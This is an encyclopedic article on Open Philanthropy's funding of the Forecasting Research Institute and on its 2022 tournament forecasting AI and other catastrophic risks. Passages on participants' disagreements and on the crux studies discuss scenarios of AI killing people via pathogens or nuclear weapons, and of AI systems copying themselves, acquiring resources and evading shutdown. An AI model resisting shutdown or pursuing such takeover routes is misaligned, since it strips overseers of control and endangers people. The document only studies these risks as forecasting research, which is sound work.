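# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

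## The institute, its funder and the grants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that studies how well people, and more recently AI systems, can predict events that matter for public policy. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Josh Rosenberg, now its chief executive, founded it with several colleagues and announced it in December 2022. It is best known for work on catastrophic risk. Its first major publication reported the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters put probabilities on human extinction and lesser disasters. Later projects survey experts about AI and test AI systems as forecasters. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has recommended about $17.8 million in grants to the institute. ("Recommended" is the formal term: Open Philanthropy's staff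 choose the grants, and a foundation, chiefly Good Ventures, pays them.)

The institute grew out of Tetlock's existing reputation. He holds a chair at the University of Pennsylvania, with appointments in the Wharton business school and in arts and sciences, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Philip E. Tetlock* lists forecasting tournaments as his most recent work. His multiyear Good Judgment Project studied whether people could learn to make more accurate probability judgments, and the book *Superforecasting* presented its findings to the public. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. These resolve (reach a known outcome, so the forecast can be scored) soon enough to build a record on. There is little evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects such as AI, or to events decades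 away.

In its launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described the earlier research as a proof of concept, carried out in conditions that gave the cleanest evidence about forecasting rather than the most useful forecasts. The new institute would study the cases where ordinary scoring fails: very unlikely events, outcomes nobody will observe for decades, and topics too complex for a single question. It would also adapt forecasting to the needs of decision-makers, for instance by using forecasts to identify what two sides of an argument really disagree about. The plans included a quick test for spotting accurate forecasters, trees of linked questions that might give early warning of danger from AI, and "epistemic audits" of organisations' own uncertainties.

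### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

The funder had backed Tetlock for years before FRI existed. Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* records a $500,000 grant in March 2016, on the grounds that Tetlock was among the leading researchers in the field and that several staff members already followed his work. A further $1,550,000 in July 2017 paid for a system called "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster", which, according to Good Ventures' *UPenn — Philip Tetlock’s Forecasting Project*, would reward people for the quality of their contributions to a policy debate or forecasting exercise.

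Forecasting appealed to Open Philanthropy partly because its own grantmakers used it. They often write down probabilities for what a grant will achieve and check them later. Coefficient Giving argues on its Forecasting Fund page that finance and sport have learned to estimate odds and test them against results, while national security and public health still rely largely on intuition and vague language. Giving a number makes clear whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, and lets people check afterwards whose predictions deserved trust. The fund aimed to spread the practice to AI and biotechnology in particular, where a misjudgment could be disastrous.

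Open Philanthropy recognised that checking forecasts against outcomes works best for frequent events, whereas the catastrophes that most concerned it had never happened. A good deal of the money therefore went to methods for getting believable numerical forecasts on questions that nobody can score in time.

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate programme only after its first large grant to FRI. Until then, the team that made grants on AI governance also handled forecasting, as Benjamin Tereick explained in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024). Tereick had joined in August 2023 to lead the work, and by January 2024 the forecasting team had two full-time staff. By July 2025 Open Philanthropy counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million. If that count includes both of FRI's large awards, they account for more than a third of the money.

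### The grants

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $275,000 | Planning a possible large forecasting tournament (paid to the University of Pennsylvania for Tetlock's team) | Forecasting |
| December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Two grants over three years for the science of forecasting, including a new platform | Global catastrophic risks |
| March 2023 | $150,000 | A project for forecasters who disagree about AI risk | Potential risks from advanced AI |
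| September 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the XPT write-up | Global catastrophic risks |
| October 2024 | $1,071,000 | A panel of AI experts, over two years | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 | Two grants over three years for general support | Forecasting |
| — | $60,000 | Analysis of accuracy in large forecasting competitions | Forecasting |
| — | $100,000 | A forecasting benchmark for language models | Potential risks from advanced AI |

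The seven awards to FRI itself come to $17,841,675. The 2021 money went to the university and stands outside that sum.

Two awards make up 92% of the total. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* dates the first, which set up the institute, to December 2022. Open Philanthropy described its purpose as advancing forecasting "as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk" (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers). It revised the amount in June 2023. The second award, made as the first was entering its last year, put slightly more emphasis on forecasts that bear on high-stakes policy decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists research into the methodological problems of existential risk forecasts, applied work on estimating such risks, and a search for early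 warning signals.

The smaller grants funded particular studies. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* says the $150,000 grant was for bringing superforecasters and AI specialists together to find out which arguments drove their disagreement about AI. The $1,071,000 grant supported what became the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. Open Philanthropy wanted the panel to forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects, among other topics.

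By Rosenberg's account, most of FRI's funding has gone into forecasts about AI or into automating forecasting with AI. Grants with an AI programme label account for only about $1.3 million, or 7% of the money, so the two general awards must have paid for much of this work.

### Who paid for the tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, before FRI had announced itself and before the first large grant. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, presented it as a project of Tetlock's research team. Most of the money came from elsewhere. In mid-2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), approved a grant to Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and the decision psychologist Pavel Atanasov. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021*,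 the fund's payout report, that the fund paid $200,000 of the $572,000 budget and another donor covered the remaining $372,000.

Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant, hoped above all for estimates of existential risk that outsiders would take seriously. Bergal thought the best available estimates were probably those the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice*, and that a tournament with Tetlock's name on it would be taken more seriously. Bergal also noticed that the organisers knew forecasting far better than existential risk, and asked a colleague to stay in touch with them and introduce them to people in that field.

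Open Philanthropy provided nothing "specifically for the XPT", wrote Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. That wording does not rule out broader support for the team behind it. In October 2021, eight months before the XPT opened, Open Philanthropy gave Tetlock's team $275,000 to plan what *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* calls "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament" about distant and hard-to-define events. The Long-Term Future Fund had already approved the XPT by then, so the planning money may have been for a different or larger exercise. Either way, Open Philanthropy was supporting the team while it was preparing the XPT.

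In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each. The XPT report was not an entry, but Open Philanthropy gave FRI a separate $75,000 prize for it because the staff considered the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", in Schukraft's words. The superforecasters had rated the danger from AI far lower than Open Philanthropy assumed in its grantmaking.

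The XPT's forecasters gave their numbers before Open Philanthropy made its large grants, and their forecasts conflicted with the funder's views, so there is little reason to suspect that Open Philanthropy paid for an answer it liked. The analysis is more open to that suspicion, because FRI wrote up the tournament in 2023, when it already depended on Open Philanthropy's money, and chose what to report and how to frame it during that period.

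There are also several personal ties. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while chairing the Long-Term Future Fund, though the write-up presents its opinions as personal and not the employer's. Rosenberg and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy were both on one of the new boards that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, announced in 2025. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the XPT report, spent three years contracting with Open Philanthropy and Blueprint Biosecurity. Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* includes help with drafting FRI's report on AI risk and timelines in that period, but doesn't make clear who paid for it. FRI has also done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, so its funder is also a customer. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they make praise for FRI from its funder, or from the organisations around it, weaker evidence than praise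 from someone unconnected.

### Whether the money was well spent

In 2026 effective altruists began arguing over this funding. The critic who made the case against it was a forecaster who had once ranked first on a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events), and so had some reason to want forecasting to look important. The critic estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. That figure covers platforms, software and training as well as research, and FRI's listed grants make up less than a fifth of it.

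The critic argued that this sum should have produced concrete results. Animal welfare groups can count hens out of cages, and malaria charities can estimate lives saved, but the critic saw no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something people ultimately care about. The critic suspected that forecasting's supporters had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to use it on. A funder can reasonably make long-shot bets, knowing that most will fail, but the critic argued that by the same logic it must stop funding the ones that do. The critic offered a cultural explanation for the continued funding, which was that forecasting is an enjoyable game for a certain kind of person and feels like work.

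Rosenberg conceded part of this. Rosenberg had hoped for much more from forecasting, acknowledged that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI, and was unsure whether the research would prove worth the money. But Rosenberg thought the critic was judging FRI by the wrong standard, because FRI is more like a think tank or a provider of public data than a malaria charity, and the benefits of such work are diffuse and hard to count. Governments and philanthropists are spending billions on AI policy while disagreeing sharply about what AI will do. Rosenberg thought it was common sense to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions prove accurate.

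Rosenberg also distinguished FRI from prediction markets, where traders have little reason to forecast events that are decades away or very unlikely, and benefit from keeping their reasoning to themselves. Markets are also poor at answering conditional questions, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Officials tend to find these questions the most useful, and FRI pays experts to answer them.

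As for results, Rosenberg offered three sorts of evidence, and they are not equally strong.

FRI's most significant claims are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. FRI says it has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to adopt as their models grow more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. If true, this is what the critic said was missing, but an organisation asking for charitable money arguably carries the burden of proof. Rosenberg answered that FRI shows its case studies to its funders and lets them assess the value. That is some safeguard, but the critic was questioning those funders' judgment.

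The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, major newspapers and reports from the research organisation RAND all cite FRI. These citations show that people who write for policymakers find the work worth quoting, but they can't show that a policymaker chose differently because of it.

The one decision that outsiders can partly trace to the XPT is an Open Philanthropy call for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The tournament helped inspire the call, and the call's public text cites it. The forecasters had expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. They had also shown that progress on those benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Both findings are reasons to fund harder and more realistic tests.

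FRI seems to have benefited from the same call. Open Philanthropy paid the $100,000 benchmark grant through a request for proposals on "benchmarking LLM [large language model] agents on consequential real-world tasks". The grant supported a collaboration with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, and its description fits ForecastBench, FRI's test of how accurately AI systems forecast. The two calls are probably the same, since they share a subject and a funder, but this is not certain. Nothing about this is improper, but the call is weaker evidence of FRI's influence than it first appears, because the decision-maker FRI swayed was its own funder.

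Some replies to Rosenberg went further than asking for proof, and one said that influence might do harm. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 1% or below, and a reader who finds that figure absurdly low may object to AI companies taking advice from the same source. Rosenberg responded that the advice had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists roughly agree. Their agreement would not be reassuring if both groups were making the same mistake.

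Another reply observed that Rosenberg's defence depended almost entirely on its points about AI. FRI should then be compared with everything else a donor might fund to make AI safer, which is a harder standard to meet than being the best forecasting project. Rosenberg largely agreed, and proposed that these donors should fund work on measuring AI and its effects alongside technical research and governance. I think the dispute made the most progress here, because it moved from forecasting in general to a question a funder could answer, which is whether the next million dollars would do more at FRI or at another AI safety group.

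### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving has since reorganised its grantmaking in a way that will require that comparison. Its last call for forecasting proposals, on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, offered around $8–10 million and closed to applicants in early February 2026. On 25 February the call carried a notice that the Forecasting Fund was winding down and that fewer projects than planned would probably receive support. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

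This is not a judgment on FRI. Coefficient Giving says it continues "to make key forecasting grants through other funds", including Navigating Transformative AI. The February 2025 award covers three years, which should fund the institute into early 2028. Any renewal, though, will probably come from a fund whose staff compare FRI with other work on AI.

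## The 2022 tournament and its forecasts of AI catastrophe

In 2021, people who wanted an estimate of the risk of human extinction usually took it from a single book, Ord's *The Precipice*. Tetlock and Karger wanted estimates from a large group answering identical questions. Karger, by then FRI's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from public annoyance to the end of humanity. The team therefore spent about six months deciding exactly what to ask.

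The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of living humans die within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The team did not ask for forecasts of either outcome from climate change, because climate experts expected its harms to build too slowly to meet the five-year test. Ord's term "existential catastrophe" is broader and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It would include AI systems taking permanent control but leaving most people alive, which neither XPT definition would cover.

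### Recruitment and the four stages

The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. They also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked applicants for their initial views on existential risk. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them into experts and non-experts by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. It consists of experts willing to spend four months on the project, and nobody can say how well they represent their fields.

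The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results for FRI swaps these two figures, which must be a slip, since it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had concluded and could revise once more.

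All participants had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 nearer-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts, and each team summarised its members' arguments in a shared rationale. Altogether they wrote more than five million words.

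Part of the money went to cash prizes for good explanations, with teammates voting on whose comments had helped them most. For questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside to pay accurate forecasters. They used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

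Forecasters cannot be paid for the accuracy of a forecast about 2100 until the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock and co-authors finished shortly before the tournament, describes a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money by predicting another group's forecasts.

Suppose forecasters are asked for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median (the middle forecast in order of size) is 1% among superforecasters and 5% among experts. Ana believes the risk is 10%, but she predicts medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts, so her errors total one percentage point. Ben believes the risk is 2% and assumes everyone else does too, so he predicts 2% for both groups and his errors total four points. Ana earns more, and the organisers can pay her as soon as the tournament ends.

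This should produce better forecasts because, if Ana doesn't know what a careful group will say, her best approach is to study the evidence and work out what a careful person would conclude from it. The choice of group matters a lot. Karger pointed out that someone predicting a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might just say 50%.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring on about 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions that they could later score. A third had no incentive to be accurate, a third could earn money for being right, and a third could earn it for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on near-term questions, but the study didn't test whether it improves forecasts for 2100.

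The method can also reward people for guessing the consensus. A forecaster who has noticed a danger that everyone else has missed does best by leaving it out of her predictions. Superforecasters also have an advantage because they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They outscored the experts in the XPT, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

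The participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave the lowest estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among experts in the top fifth it was 0.24%. FRI suggests that these lower figures may deserve extra weight if skill at reciprocal scoring goes with accuracy in general. The expert figure comes from only five people, though, and there is another explanation for the pattern. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the XPT report published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. That mistake lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not they are right about the risk.

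The best-known XPT figures are participants' own beliefs, which the organisers asked for separately from the predictions that earned money. The report mainly uses these unrewarded answers, which are best read as considered opinions.

### What the two groups forecast

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar gives these medians, with the AI specialists standing for the experts:

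| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups' median forecasts for extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and solar flares, were about 0.004%, so experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Karger suspects that the groups agreed because the historical record gives a base rate (a past frequency to start from) for natural causes but not for AI.

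Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

Participants disagreed about how hard it would be for an AI to kill nearly everyone. Sceptics said that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places which an AI would gain little by attacking, and that people would fight back. Worried participants replied that an AI might use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of critical systems.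 One side expected the gains in efficiency to be irresistible, while the other expected caution and regulation to prevent it.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about what it would do to the world. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave only 2–3%.

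Another question asked when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) exists. Using his public statement avoids a disputed definition and is easier to check, but the answer depends on his standards. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030 and 21% by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Only five domain experts answered, too few for a useful comparison. Some other forecasters expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, though by its own definition.

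### Why so few people changed their minds

The AI experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% between the first private forecasts and the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, and the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

Persuasion may not explain even that. Karger thought news about AI safety during the tournament might have reassured the experts. Many of them also dropped out, and if the more worried ones left at a higher rate, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

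Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, blamed both strong prior beliefs and the format. In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that they were just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would end there. The organisers had left people to argue in an online forum, with no calls and nobody to help a pair find the source of their disagreement. One participant thought written comments, read hours or days apart, were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. The discussions were also restricted because the funders worried that talking about engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. A biology expert said these restrictions made it harder to persuade superforecasters.

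In the journal version, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

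Someone who honestly thinks the danger will come from AI systems that don't exist yet would likely show that pattern too, because they would have no reason to make unusual forecasts for the next two years. The finding is consistent with the psychological explanation but doesn't show that it is right.

FRI also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general, and arguments about AI would do little to settle that.

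### Reception

The report came out in July 2023, when public interest in AI risk was high. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* presented the superforecasters as the optimists and the AI experts as the pessimists, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* repeated its figures.

In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked what readers should do if, like Alexander, they thought AI far more dangerous than the superforecasters did. Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics was too little to absorb them. But Alexander was uneasy about dismissing experts whenever their reasoning seemed weak, since believers in conspiracy theories do the same.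 As a compromise, Alexander considered acting on the consensus while leaving one's own estimate unchanged, so that people who learn from each other's estimates don't count the same opinions twice.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, assessed the working paper and later used an AI model to compare it with the journal version. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, it reported that some changes seemed to reflect its evaluators' comments, but that the authors had not adopted several larger suggestions, including additional statistical analysis.

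### What the objections would do to the numbers

Many critics doubted that the experts were typical. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long regarded AI as a serious threat. One reader of FRI's announcement added that joining a four-month debate about existential risk is an odd choice for a busy academic, so the experts who joined may have been more open than most to unusual conclusions. If either criticism is right, a more typical sample of AI specialists would probably have put the chance of extinction below 3%.

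Karger replied that selection could also work the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters refused because they thought the risks weren't real. Their absence would have raised the superforecasters' median, but only slightly. Karger was also reassured that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. The resemblance is weaker support than it seems, because participants saw a list of earlier predictions, mostly around 5%. A contributor to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the experts had anchored on that list, which alone would have produced the resemblance.

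Participation was another weak point. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments. Another, whom the organisers had apparently classed as a superforecaster, said only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Karger admitted that some exchanges resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand, but said that others were excellent and that no earlier study had got this much engagement from such people.

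Karger regarded the dropouts as a serious problem for measuring changes of mind, but not for the final medians, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts. That is reasonable if better discussion would have had as little effect as the actual discussion did. It is hard to guess which way it would have pushed the forecasts. Some participants complained that the superforecasters knew too little about AI, while another said that most of those worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. FRI later had a smaller group argue about AI for much longer, and they hardly converged either.

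Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. If their skill doesn't extend to technical subjects or distant dates, their 0.38% estimate deserves no special weight. The experts' 3% estimate could still be wrong, because the experts have no record on such questions either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found no correlation between accuracy on the shorter-term forecasts and beliefs about existential risk, so those forecasts haven't settled which estimate is better.

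Karger advises using both figures and seeing whether a decision changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, and his answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

The most damaging objection concerns how people estimate very small probabilities, and the evidence for it comes from FRI's own research. In a separate survey of several hundred members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, such as the chance of dying from lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. When FRI later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps because they had only ever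 meant "very unlikely".

If experts and superforecasters responded as the public did, the extinction figures could be too high by orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a smaller effect could be enormous, since the public's estimate had fallen by a factor of about 600,000. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

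The annual risks in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* imply that, excluding answers of exactly zero, about one participant in twenty put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a million. The lowest nonzero answer was about one in 100 billion. Probably no one can tell such small odds apart by judgement alone. This is less of a problem for the experts' 12% forecast of an AI catastrophe, because people have more experience with chances of that size.

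Finally, the forecasts are old. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since found that they underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. Would they have given much higher risks if they had expected faster progress? A survey after the tournament offers a rough answer. It asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, which raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the main results because only some participants answered.)

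So even superforecasters who felt certain of AGI by 2070 would, by their own account, have given much lower odds of catastrophe than the experts did. But AGI in 2030 may be more dangerous than AGI in 2070, because it leaves less time for the safety research and regulation that the sceptics were counting on. The survey had no question about a date that early.

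## Later studies of why forecasters disagree about AI

Experts and superforecasters might have moved closer together in the XPT with more time, better-informed opponents and some help finding the source of their disagreement. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

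*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this group. Their forecasts therefore show what able proponents of the worried view believe, but are weak evidence of the views of AI experts in general.

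Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This is a little broader than the XPT's definition of extinction, but both exclude permanent AI control of a large surviving population.

The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. Each had to summarise the other's position before they looked for cruxes together. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

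A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast on a larger question. The participants and FRI's staff suggested about 250 cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 short forecasting questions, which took participants about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From their answers, FRI calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

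The groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to growing attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups disagree. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other group's own. This is moderate evidence against the idea that understanding the case for AI risk would be enough to make superforecasters worried.

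### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

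The median concerned participant thought there was a 25% chance that METR would find these abilities, while the median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance. But either result would leave the groups' median forecasts of catastrophe more than 20 percentage points apart. If METR found the abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, and the concerned group's would stay at about 25%. If METR didn't find them, the concerned group's median would fall to about 23%.

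Part of the reason is that a forecaster at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because that would imply a forecast above 0.1% today. Also, 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100, so much of what matters would still be unknown then. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people may picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defeating a government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless test that technically meets the criteria.

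The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the XPT's superforecasters would raise their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5% by 2030. The most informative one for the concerned group was whether three of five named alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among its own peers. FRI thinks this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, though it could be simple deference.

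A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would reduce the concerned group's median to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics cared more about demonstrated harm and about whether anyone could build a weapon capable of killing everyone. Some popular topics of debate were not useful as cruxes. For example, whether US economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group.

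### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The median probability that AI able to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would exist by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI also asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%.

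The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon danger would follow the arrival of powerful AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans reached their continents.

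The thousand-year question, however, covered both a longer period and milder outcomes. Milder outcomes alone are probably not enough to explain the agreement. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, which is also less severe than existential catastrophe, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

The 405-year difference between forecasts of displacement may partly reflect different readings of the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that served them well, or people gradually enhancing themselves until they became AIs.

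### Conditional trees

FRI was meanwhile developing a more systematic way to find cruxes. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. They then imagined that the event had happened and named a later one, typically continuing through three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a tree in which each event has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and each path leads to a revised forecast of extinction. FRI's staff turned the suggested events into 75 precisely worded questions.

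To rank them, FRI used a measure called value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Here is an example with invented numbers. Clara thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI. She gives a 20% chance that an AI will evade shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 30% if it did and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Weighted by their likelihood, those forecasts average back to where she started:

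$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 10\%$$

They have to, because if Clara expected to end up more worried on average, she should be more worried now.

Writing $U$ for the ultimate outcome and $C$ for the crux, the value of information is

$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U|C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

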